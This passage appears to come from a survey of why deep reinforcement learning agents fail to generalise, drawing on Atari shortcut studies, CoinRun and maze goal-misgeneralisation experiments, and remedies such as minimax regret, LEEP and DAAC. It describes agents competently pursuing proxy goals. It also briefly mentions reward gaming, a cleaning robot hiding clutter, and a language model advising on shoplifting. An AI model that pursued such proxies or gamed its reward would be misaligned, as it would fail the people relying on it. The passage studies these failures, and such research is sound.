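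The third explanation was that the Amidar agent had learned to notice nearby enemies, because enemies close to the player seemed to stand out more on the maps. Atrey and colleagues checked 1,000 frames and found no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its importance on the map. Moving the enemies closer made almost no difference. The researchers recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing these by intervention. Pong fits this advice, since the map highlighted three objects that might matter and hiding one of them exposed the problem.

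### Simplified versions of many games

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar failures across many games. Their tool, HackAtari, changes values in a game's memory while the game runs, and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Most are simplifications, which people should play at least as well as the original. Delfosse and Blüml give the examples of crossing a road where no cars are driving and playing Pong against a weaker opponent.

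Standard model-free agents systematically performed worse on these simplified versions. Blüml and colleagues also found large drops in performance when they tested image-trained agents on simpler or slightly changed versions of 11 games.

An agent's score can drop sharply and still be above the human level. Researchers usually rescale Atari scores so that random play counts as 0 and a reference human as 100. On this scale, an agent that starts at 500 can lose 60 per cent of its score and still have 200. The drops therefore show that agents often play worse on easier versions than on the original games, but not that people would beat them on every easier version.

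In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) extended the test to a wider set of changes. They rebuilt more than 45 Atari games to run faster and be easier to modify, trained PPO agents on 15 of them, and tested the agents on modified versions without further training. Scores generally fell, and improvements were rare. But this wider set includes changes that don't simplify the game. The system can, for instance, turn a bonus into a penalty, which no player could know in advance. A fall in scores across such a mixture shows that agents are sensitive to change, but it is weaker evidence of shortcuts than a fall on a game that has become easier.

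### Does failure mean that the agent learned the wrong thing?

TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, a summary of several of these studies, treats the failures on easier games as evidence of shortcuts. This is well supported in Pong, where researchers found a cue that was almost perfectly correlated with the right one, saw it in a readable agent's rule, and showed that play collapsed without it. They also fixed the fault by removing the cue during training. A drop in score alone is much weaker evidence, because it can have other causes.

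An agent may fail because the change removes a source of points. In Kangaroo, the documented goal is for the mother kangaroo to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but an agent can earn more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. HackAtari can stop the monkeys from appearing. An agent that has learned to punch them would then lose its main source of reward, and its fault is better described as pursuing the wrong goal than as misreading a cue.

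A game that is simpler for people can be unfamiliar to a network. Witty and colleagues found evidence of this in Amidar by comparing the network's internal activity on changed boards with its activity in training. The activity differed most for filled segments and new starting places, where the agent also played worst. Perhaps the agent had no useful rule for these boards, rather than a wrong one. Random opening moves helped, which fits this explanation, since they gave the agent experience of more varied positions.

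An agent that stands still because a segment is already filled has not learned to play Amidar in any general sense, even if it fails only because the situation is unfamiliar. An agent that lacks experience needs more varied training, but one that relies on a shortcut needs training in which the shortcut stops working. More games of ordinary Pong would not stop an agent from relying on the opponent's paddle, because the paddle follows the ball in all of them.

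People also judge what counts as easier by their own standard, and they come to Atari games with years of experience of moving objects, traffic and other games. An agent's network usually starts with random weights and sees only the screen, so a change that makes a game easier for people may not make it easier for the agent.

The HackAtari study uses simplifications so that a fall in score cannot be blamed on a harder task. Blüml and colleagues report that, in earlier work with HackAtari, deep agents trained on the variations did as well on them as on the originals, which shows that the networks can play the changed games. This does not answer the objection about prior knowledge, because training on a variation makes it familiar. A drop on a simplified game is fair evidence that an agent does not adapt as a person should, but it does not show how much of the problem comes from the learning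 method and how much from the agent's lack of background knowledge.

An agent can also play well with a poor model of the game. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents that, like Dreamer, improve their policies using a learned model. Four scored between 17.7 and 20.8 in Pong. The games their models predicted looked consistent when the agents' original policies chose the actions. But when the researchers froze each model and let a separately trained policy choose the actions, balls and paddles disappeared, and balls changed direction for no reason.

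Lu and colleagues also trained new policies entirely inside the frozen models and tested them in the real game. STORM had scored 18.7, but a new policy trained in its model lost every point. For Simulus, the score fell from 20.8 to −11.6. They suggest that a model can help an agent learn if it is accurate near the agent's current play and the agent keeps collecting new experience to correct it. They tried to test this by freezing the model partway through training, which harmed some agents but not others. These experiments did not change the rules of Pong, so they are not evidence of the paddle shortcut. They do show that a high score is poor evidence that an agent can predict the game outside its usual play.

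### Do agents do better with objects?

If a network picks up misleading details from the screen, one remedy is to give it information about objects instead of images. SCoBots, which work this way, roughly matched or beat image-trained agents on all nine Atari games in the study that introduced them. But researchers at TU Darmstadt report that object-based agents also do badly on simplified games, and the original SCoBot still learned the Pong shortcut. Fixing this required a person to recognise that the opponent's position was the problem.

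Blüml and colleagues tried several versions of a less specific method, which keeps the screen image but hides everything outside the objects. An object mask preserves each object's appearance, while a binary mask replaces each object with a white box. Class masks give each type of object its own colour, and planes put each type in a separate image. The table compares these with ordinary screen images and with a list of object positions. All the agents trained on normal Pong.

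| Input | Normal opponent | Lazy opponent | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen images | 21.00 | −4.38 | not given |
| Object masks | 21.00 | 20.00 | 21.00 |
| Binary masks | 21.00 | 11.25 | 21.00 |
| Class masks | 21.00 | 8.25 | 21.00 |
| Planes | 21.00 | 12.44 | 21.00 |
| List of positions | 21.00 | −21.00 | −20.88 |

The masked agents could see the opponent's paddle during training, yet they handled its absence perfectly. The researchers attribute this to the design of image networks, which are built to pick up relations between things that are close together. The ball bounces off the agent's own paddle, while the opponent's paddle is on the other side of the screen, so this tendency favours the ball once the background is removed. A list of positions doesn't mark the ball as nearer or more relevant than the opponent, and the agent that used such a list failed completely. A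 small built-in assumption about what matters was thus enough to remove most of the problem, which also bears on the objection about prior knowledge.

Masks did not help in every game. They made agents more robust to changes in colour and appearance, but changes to how the game behaved still caused large drops in performance. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, scores fell sharply when the vehicles moved differently.

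In River Raid, where the player flies along a river, masking made one failure worse. The masks hide the river, but the masked agents still scored about 8,000 in the original game, slightly more than agents that saw the whole screen. When the researchers changed the river's course, the agents with the full screen scored 6,689 and the masked agents scored below 3,000. The masked agents had presumably learned the usual course without seeing it, and could not see the new one.

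## When does a capable agent pursue the wrong goal?

An agent that has learned the wrong cue can fail in two ways when that cue stops being reliable. Some agents stop playing well, like the Pong agents, which began to lose once the opponent's paddle stopped moving. Others keep playing skilfully but head for the wrong place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguished these two failures in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and gave the first experimental demonstrations of the second in deep reinforcement learning.

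### Lost skill and misdirected skill

In a capability failure, the agent stops doing anything sensible. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a game-playing agent that fails when the contrast of its screen images changes. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue something other than its training reward. This can do more damage than the accidents an incompetent agent causes, because a competent agent can use its skills to reach very bad situations.

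Goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to teach real skills. It also requires a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one during training but not later. Most realistic tasks meet both conditions, so the outcome depends largely on which goal is easier for the network to learn. A proxy may be simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent signs of progress.

To make "appears to pursue" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes. The first treats the policy as an agent seeking some goal R, and the second treats it as a device that follows some fixed rule d:

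p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Each sum runs over all the candidates, and η is a candidate's weight before anyone has observed the policy. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are more probable, on average, under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

The researchers tested this definition on scripted paths through a small grid. A policy that took the shortest route to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. A policy that went straight to the goal's new location also scored 0.9999, so only the reward distinguishes competent pursuit of the wrong goal from success. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the researchers judged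 the video game agents by watching their behaviour.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is always at the far right. They then moved the coin to random places that the player could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

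Counting these failures takes care because an agent can run into a coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 new levels. But a policy that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50 per cent. The researchers think the trained agent's small lead could come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

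In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found the same behaviour with a different training algorithm. Making the coin invisible barely changed their agent's reward, which suggests that the agent had been collecting coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than one would expect if the coin were invisible, so the coin may have had some influence on that agent.

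When 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, goal misgeneralisation fell to roughly a third of its previous rate, and raising that share reduced it further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and their agent still learned to collect coins anywhere.

**Location in a maze.** Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent, controlling a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position during training helped more slowly than variety had in the previous experiment. The agent kept relying on location until the cheese was placed at random within quite a large region around the corner.

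In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks, trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region at the corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Three distances, including that from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. The network therefore seems to contain both goals, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

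In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow line in a random place. In the test, the agent could choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. The agent seems to prefer colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version and found that an apparent preference for colour or shape was partly an arbitrary choice of colour channel. The network receives a screen image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line through either. When the test offered a green line instead of a red one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem. The agents' training differed only in the random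 seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. When agents chose between a red line and a green one on a black background, they split about evenly. That choice accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line.

**Keys and chests.** The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still routinely collected all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. These detours show that the agent had learned to pursue keys. A lower score would be weak evidence of this, because the test levels contain fewer chests.

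### The actor and the critic disagree

In these experiments, each PPO agent's actor and critic shared an image-processing network. Langosco and colleagues asked whether the two had learned the same goal in CoinRun. They first compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had learned to disregard it, as the actor had.

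They then let the player walk through the end wall. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin would have been in training. If the actor had shared that goal, it would have stopped there or come back, but it went through the wall and continued right all 114 times it reached it. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

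The actor and critic are inconsistent if we read the actor's choice as a judgement about where reward lies. The choice then implies that the far side of the wall is better, while the critic's values imply that it is worse. But a trained PPO actor does not use its critic to choose actions, so it may keep moving right without representing the far side as better. This is therefore a weaker case of inconsistency than a single critic giving two incompatible values.

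### Correct rewards and faulty rewards

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since agents got it only for reaching the coin. Shah and colleagues argue that an agent can still learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, because several goals can earn the same reward in training. Most of their examples were built to show this, but one arose in an agent that other researchers had trained for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

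Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, doing far worse than a random policy. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. This was a capability failure, and the agent lost less reward because doing nothing avoids the penalties. The agent had also been trained to predict the partner's position, which may have made following it easier to learn.

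Gaming a faulty reward is a different problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that is rewarded for minimising visible clutter, so it might hide things under tables. Its designers would need to write a better reward, because hiding things scores highly on the existing one. The CoinRun agent's reward needs no correction, and the agent scores badly on it because it lacks experience of coins in other places.

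Goal misgeneralisation can be hard to distinguish from the effects of faulty feedback when nobody knows exactly what the feedback was. Shah and colleagues consider InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model that gave advice on stealing from a shop. This could be goal misgeneralisation if its training hardly covered harmful requests, but the feedback was at fault if human raters preferred such answers.

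### Is it a goal or a habit?

The CoinRun agent may not have a goal, because "always move right" is a rule that needs no destination. Armstrong and colleagues' random policy followed little more than that rule and collected nearly as many coins. With a permeable wall, the actor did not stop where the level normally ends, which also suggests that it had no destination. Langosco and colleagues' own definition partly supports this objection, because they call a fixed rule such as "always move right" a device.

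*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because tests of behaviour depend on prior assumptions about goals and tests of a network's internal activity depend on how researchers interpret it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behaviour can in principle identify a goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly. A misgeneralising agent is unlikely to meet the second of these assumptions.

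One reply is to define goals by behaviour alone. Shah and colleagues call a goal consistent with an agent's behaviour if the agent performs that task well, whether or not it represents or desires the goal. On this definition, "reach the end of the level" is a fair summary of what the agent does in ordinary CoinRun levels. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes the stricter test of changing the environment to see whether the agent adapts. The ordinary CoinRun agent does not adapt when the coin moves, so it never intended to get the coin. An agent trained with varied coin positions does adapt. This test is good at ruling goals out, but an agent that fails to seek the coin does not necessarily seek the end of the level.

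The maze experiments provide better evidence that agents have goals. Mini and colleagues found 11 of the 128 channels at one depth in the network whose activity marked the position of the cheese. Increasing one of the 32,768 activation values at that depth often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze, though it could not send the agent everywhere. An agent with only a fixed habit of moving up and right would not respond in this way. However, the channels they found represent the cheese, which is the intended goal, rather than the corner.

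Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents' preferences were consistent. They trained 108 agents to reach either one coloured shape or two in sequence, and offered each agent 276 pairs of objects in new mazes. For each agent, they scored every object so that a larger difference between two scores meant a stronger preference. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents had never had to choose between two rewarding objects during training, so their training did not require consistent preferences.

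"Goal" therefore describes the maze agents reasonably well, while "habit" may suit the CoinRun actor better. The choice matters when it changes how we expect the agent to behave. For example, an agent seeking the end wall should turn back after passing through it, whereas an agent with a habit of moving right should not.

### Training on the levels that matter

Moving the coin in a few training levels works if the designers already know that its position might mislead the agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a method that finds such levels without requiring designers to know the proxy in advance. The method relies on regret, the best possible return in a level minus the agent's return.

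Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can produce this agent. Minimax regret training adds an adversary that chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and trains the agent to make that highest regret as low as possible. For the agent that always goes to the corner, the adversary would choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the agent's regret could approach 1.

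Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved both halves of this argument. If the levels that expose the proxy make up at most a share ε of training, a policy that pursues the proxy can come within ε of the best average return. But a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is within ε of the best return on any mix of levels. The second result assumes the policy can see the whole level, and a weaker version holds when it can't.

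In practice, the adversary has to find the levels and estimate the regret. The researchers compared ordinary training on random levels with two existing methods. One stores and replays levels with high regret, and the other, ACCEL, also makes small edits to them. The tasks were a maze with cheese usually in the corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests.

Ordinary training produced the wrong goal in the corner maze and in keys and chests until about 10 per cent of levels exposed the proxy. In the dish maze, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze at 1 per cent. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

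The exact regret was calculated with a program that solved each maze, but this is seldom possible in a realistic task. The practical alternative estimates regret by treating the highest return so far in a level as the best possible return. This failed in keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Chests are rare in the levels that expose the proxy, so an agent seldom achieves a high return there by chance, and the estimate understates its regret. The method also needs a correct reward in these unusual levels. The adversary can select a level that separates the two goals only if the training levels include one or its edits can create one.

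Other work tries to correct the agent instead of its levels. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and learn to reject those they can't reach. It uses the term "delusion" for a false estimate that a target is reachable, and argues that reducing delusions should also reduce goal misgeneralisation. However, its methods were not designed for that problem, and an agent using them would presumably still accept a wrong target that is easy to reach.

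Retraining may not remove a wrong goal either. Brown and Young found that agents trained for one object and then another still favoured features of the first, even when the second object did not share them. Their model predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, using 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But they trained each agent with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show that the seed alone can change which object an agent prefers.

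## Why does success in training fail to carry over?

Many different policies can earn a high score on the same training levels, and only some of them work elsewhere. In CoinRun, for example, running to the end of the level earned the same reward as fetching the coin until researchers moved the coin. Training often produces a policy that fails, and the possible causes include gaps or misleading details in a limited set of levels, the learning rule, the design of the network and the agent's narrow experience. These causes would need different remedies, so experiments can help to tell them apart.

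### Facts that the training levels leave open

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, attribute the problem to missing information. In Biedenkapp's example, the agent could not see which setting it was in. Ghosh and colleagues argue that an agent can face the same difficulty even when everything is visible on the screen, because it did not learn from its training levels how to interpret all of it.

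They imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a map. The robot can learn the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours reading the map. But if it misreads the maps of more than 5 per cent of new zoos, looking through the windows would work better in new zoos.

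The researchers tested this idea by turning image classification into a game. The agent sees a picture of a clothing item and guesses which of ten labels is correct. A wrong guess costs one point, and the agent then guesses again at the same picture. The episode ends when it guesses correctly or after 20 guesses.

Suppose the training data support three labels for an unfamiliar picture, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows how many guesses different strategies need when the number of guesses is unlimited.

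| Strategy | Average guesses needed |
|---|---|
| Always guess the likeliest label | 1 half the time, otherwise never correct |
| Start with the likeliest and eliminate wrong guesses | 1.7 |
| Guess the likeliest once, then guess at random | 2.5 |
| Sample each guess by the square roots of the probabilities | 2.9 |
| Sample each guess by the probabilities | 3 |
| Guess at random throughout | 3 |

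Elimination takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 guesses on average. Suppose an agent instead samples each label with the probability p that it is correct. When that label is correct, the agent needs 1/p guesses on average, so each label adds p × 1/p = 1 to the overall average. The total for three labels is 3, the same as choosing uniformly at random each time. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the square-root rule is the best strategy for an agent without memory, but here it saves only about 0.1 guesses, while remembering which guesses were wrong saves 1.3.

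Standard training produces the strategy in the first row. Every training picture has one correct label, so the best policy names it immediately. When the researchers trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures, it learned to give the same answer to a picture every time, so if its first answer to a new picture was wrong, it repeated that answer until the episode ended. They compared it with a version that guessed at random after its first mistake, and with a classifier that eliminated its wrong guesses. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but DQN did worst on new ones. Poor exploration can't explain this, because the researchers had filled DQN's memory with every possible guess for every training picture.

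To state the problem generally, they imagine all the environments that are consistent with the agent's training, each with a probability. Every episode takes place in one of these environments, but the agent doesn't know which. They call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observed Markov decision process, which is a task with hidden facts, and "epistemic" means that the facts are hidden only because the agent has not learned enough. The expected return of a policy π in the test is then

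J(π) = Σ P(M | D) J_M(π)

where M runs over the possible environments, D is the training data, P(M | D) is the probability of each environment given those data, and J_M(π) is the policy's expected return in it. The formula is exact if the probabilities assigned before training were right. The best policy usually needs memory, since events during the episode help to reveal which environment the agent is in.

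A policy that is optimal in nearly every possible environment can still be a poor choice. For example, suppose an agent could be in either of two environments. An action earns 1 point per step in the first, which has a probability of 99 per cent, and loses 200 points per step in the second. Doing nothing earns 0 in both. Always taking the action is optimal in the likelier environment, but its average return is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01 per step. An agent that randomly takes the action half the time loses half as much on average.

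This account fits the CoinRun agent that kept jumping against the end wall while the coin was in view behind the agent. An agent that treated both the coin and the wall as possible goals would have gone back for the coin after reaching the wall earned no reward. Repeating failed actions may also partly explain why greedy play scored below random play in some Procgen games.

Ghosh and colleagues propose a remedy called LEEP, which trains four PPO policies, each on a different random sample of the training levels. It penalises each policy for departing from a combined policy, which is formed by taking the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1. With two policies, if one gives left a probability of 0.9 and right 0.1, and the other gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the combined probabilities are 0.53 and 0.47. The agent therefore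 acts more randomly where the policies disagree, which is where the training levels leave the best action uncertain.

The researchers trained LEEP on 200 levels of each of four Procgen games. It scored higher than PPO on new levels of maze, heist and dodgeball, and matched it on bigfish. When they trained on only 50 maze levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below the untrained policy's score, but LEEP's did not.

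These results are weaker evidence for the theory than the guessing game is. LEEP's final policy has no memory, so it can't rule out actions that have failed. An ensemble of policies without the penalty also beat PPO in the maze, though by less, so part of the gain comes from combining policies. The theory also explains only why misreading a new level can hurt performance so much, not why the network misreads it.

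### What an agent gains from repeated levels

Training on a fixed set of levels also gives the agent information that it won't have on new ones. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) compare the result to speedrunning, in which a player who has memorised a level finishes it as fast as possible. The player can take a running jump without seeing where it ends because they remember that the landing place is safe, but the same jump is reckless on a new level, where they don't know what is there.

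Bertran and colleagues treat each training level as an instance, which always responds to the same sequence of actions in the same way. An agent can therefore get more reward by recognising the level and repeating what worked there. It might recognise the level by its background, or by a layout feature that no other level has, such as two enemies before the first platform.

The best policy for a finite set of instances can provably be a bad policy for the game as a whole. Suppose a player repeatedly chooses between eleven buttons that pay out at random, one of them 60 per cent of the time and the others 30 per cent. The best general policy always presses the 60 per cent button. But if the game repeats with the same outcomes, an agent can memorise which buttons pay at each step. At least one button pays at 99 per cent of steps, so this agent almost always wins. In a new game with fresh outcomes,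 its memorised choices would pay only about 35 per cent of the time, assuming it had picked at random among the buttons that paid.

The researchers also proved a limit on the average difference between a policy's expected return on its training levels and in the game as a whole:

average difference ≤ √( 2C² × I / n )

where n is the number of training levels, C measures the range of possible returns, and I is the amount of information that the policy contains about which levels it trained on. Four times as many levels halve the limit if I stays the same. A policy that contains no information about its particular levels has no gap on average.

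They then trained agents on CoinRun, where a completed level earns 10 points. The table gives average returns.

| Training | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 levels, basic method | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| 500 levels, with regularisation | 9.36 | 7.99 |
| 500 levels, with a consensus policy | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

The agent with unlimited levels is much better at CoinRun in general, but it scores lower on the 500 training levels than the agent that trained only on those. Further training on the 500 levels would therefore reward it for becoming worse at the game. On training levels that both agents completed, the agent with unlimited levels also took an average of 4.65 steps longer, in episodes that typically last 45 to 50 steps, compared with 1.51 steps longer on new levels. One would expect this if the other agent was speedrunning its training levels,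 although the differences varied widely from level to level.

As a remedy, the researchers divided the 500 levels into groups, trained a separate policy for each group, and used the average of these policies, called the consensus policy, to play every level during training. If a risky jump works only in one group's levels, the other policies give it a low probability, so the agent rarely makes it. The agent did worse on new levels when each group's own policy played that group's levels during training instead.

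### Cues in the picture

A level's appearance alone can also mislead an agent. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where the agent earns reward by moving right, and tested them on 11 others. Importance maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, as well as clouds and other background objects. All of these change as Sonic moves through a level, so the agent can use them to work out how far it has got and what to do next.

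Since importance maps can mislead, the researchers also changed what the agent saw. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the target training reward of 5,000, so the scoreboard contained enough information to play the training levels. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with a small network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with a deeper one, with a standard deviation of about 40 between training runs. The agents had therefore relied on the scoreboard to some extent, but covering it fixed only a small part of the problem.

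To isolate this problem, Song and colleagues built tasks in which only the appearance changes between levels. One part of the agent's observation represents the state the same way in every level, and another part represents it differently in each. If the agent fails on a new level, it must be because it relied on the part that changed.

In the simplest case, the agent trains on one level and chooses its action by adding up weighted inputs. It can put a weight of α on the stable part of the input and 1 − α on the level-specific part. Every value of α gives the same actions in training, so the training score is the same for all of them, but only α = 1 is safe on a new level. For a one-step version of this task, the researchers proved that ordinary gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a network's weights, leaves some weight on the level-specific part.

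Larger networks did not necessarily memorise more. In one test, the agent saw only the part that changes between levels, so it could succeed only by memorising. The smallest of three image networks could learn 30 levels this way but not 50. A slightly larger one could learn two but not five, and the largest could not learn even two. The largest generalised best of the three, and the smallest generalised worst. In CoinRun, Song and colleagues trained 16 networks of different designs on 100 levels. All scored 9 or 10 out of 10 in training, but their scores on new levels ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. A network's design therefore affects which policy it learns, even among policies that do equally well in training.

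### Why a critic needs details that an actor does not

Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that a PPO agent has a particular reason to learn details of its training levels. They compared two levels of the Procgen game Ninja that start the same way except for their colours and background. The best first move is the same in both, but a PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. The only reward is 10 points at the end, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, for example, the opening position is worth 10 × 0.99²⁴ = 7.9 in the short level and 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 6.1 in the long one.

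The actor can ignore the background, but the critic can't predict both values correctly without using a feature that distinguishes the levels. The critic may learn that a black background means a higher value than a blue one. PPO usually trains the actor and critic with a shared network, so these details can influence the actor's choices.

A critic's accurate value estimate on a training level may reflect memory of that level rather than an ability to judge similar positions. Raileanu and Fergus tracked the value estimates of a PPO agent through one of its 200 training levels and found that they rose almost in a straight line towards the end. The estimates apparently reflected how much of the level remained, even though the screen did not show this. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show the same pattern.

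Giving the actor and critic separate networks does not solve the problem alone. In earlier work, agents trained this way learned much less, even on their training levels, because the actor's training signal is sparse and noisy. When the two share a network, the critic's task normally helps it learn to interpret the screen. Raileanu and Fergus replaced this help by training the actor's network to predict each action's advantage over the policy's usual behaviour, which depends less on how far away the end of the level is.

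They tested the method, DAAC, and an extended version, IDAAC, on all 16 Procgen games. IDAAC also discourages the actor's network from representing which of two screens came earlier in a level. The table gives average scores, scaled so that PPO's is 100.

| Method | Training levels | All levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the training levels. Like DAAC, it separates the actor from the critic, but it still uses value predictions to train the actor's network. DAAC did better than PPG in the wider test, so its advantage there does not come from learning the training levels more thoroughly. The extension added only 1.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

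Raileanu and Fergus also tested two alternatives to DAAC in four of the games. One kept separate networks but had the actor's network predict values instead of advantages, and the other used a single network to predict values and advantages. Both did worse than DAAC on new levels. DAAC's critic still appeared to memorise the lengths of its training levels, but this harmed the actor less because the critic had its own network. These comparisons are good evidence that learning values can damage a policy, though Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theoretical explanation for why advantages work better.

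They also report that PPO agents trained on more levels had less accurate critics on those levels and did better on new ones. This is weaker evidence, because training on more levels could cause both results even if the critic had no effect on the policy.

### Does the learning rule favour memorisation?

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, suspect that bootstrapping itself encourages networks to memorise. Their argument rests on interference, which measures how an update for one state affects the network's error in another. For states u and v it is

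ρ = ∇J(u) · ∇J(v)

where J is the error and ∇J is its gradient, the list of numbers that shows how the error changes with each weight in the network. A learning step of size α for state u changes the error in v by about −αρ. If ρ is 2 and α is 0.1, the error in v falls by about 0.2. If ρ is 0, learning about u has no effect on v, as in a table with a separate entry for each state. A negative ρ means that learning about one state makes the other estimate worse.

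A network needs some interference to generalise at all, but it can generalise wrongly if an update spreads to states where it doesn't belong. Bengio and colleagues studied how much interference different kinds of training produce and how this relates to the generalisation gap.

Researchers trained agents to identify what was shown in photographs of objects and house numbers. An agent starts with a small window at the centre of a photograph and moves the window to reveal more. The researchers compared agents trained by a version of DQN with ordinary classifiers that saw the whole picture. With enough training pictures, DQN agents with less interference tended to have larger generalisation gaps. In the classifiers, the relationship was reversed.

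They then measured how far learning spreads in three Atari games. When a network learned to copy the values of an expert agent, an update for one moment also improved its estimates for about ten steps before and after. When it learned by bootstrapping, the benefit was less than a tenth as large and faded faster. In Ms Pac-Man, they also varied λ, a parameter that sets how much the training target relies on later estimates rather than on the rewards that actually followed. With less bootstrapping, the updates for neighbouring moments became more alike.

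*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) supports this view and offers a mechanism. It reports that temporal difference learning first fits the parts of the value function that change sharply between states. This leads the network to treat similar states separately, so value-based agents come to update each state's estimate largely on its own, as a lookup table would. In networks trained by policy gradient methods such as PPO, an update for one state has more effect on the policy in others. A possible remedy is distillation, which avoids bootstrapping by training a network to copy a trained agent.

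The Atari experiments show that bootstrapping reduces the spread of learning, but they don't show that this causes failure on new levels, because the games had no new levels to test. In the photograph task, the number of training pictures accounted for nearly all the variation in the generalisation gap. Networks trained without bootstrapping to predict ordinary numerical data also behaved somewhat like the DQN agents, so part of the effect may come from predicting numbers instead of choosing between categories. The bootstrapping explanation applies better to DQN than to PPO, the algorithm used for most of the CoinRun and Procgen results, because PPO's actor learns by policy gradients, although its critic bootstraps.

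### What a network can represent

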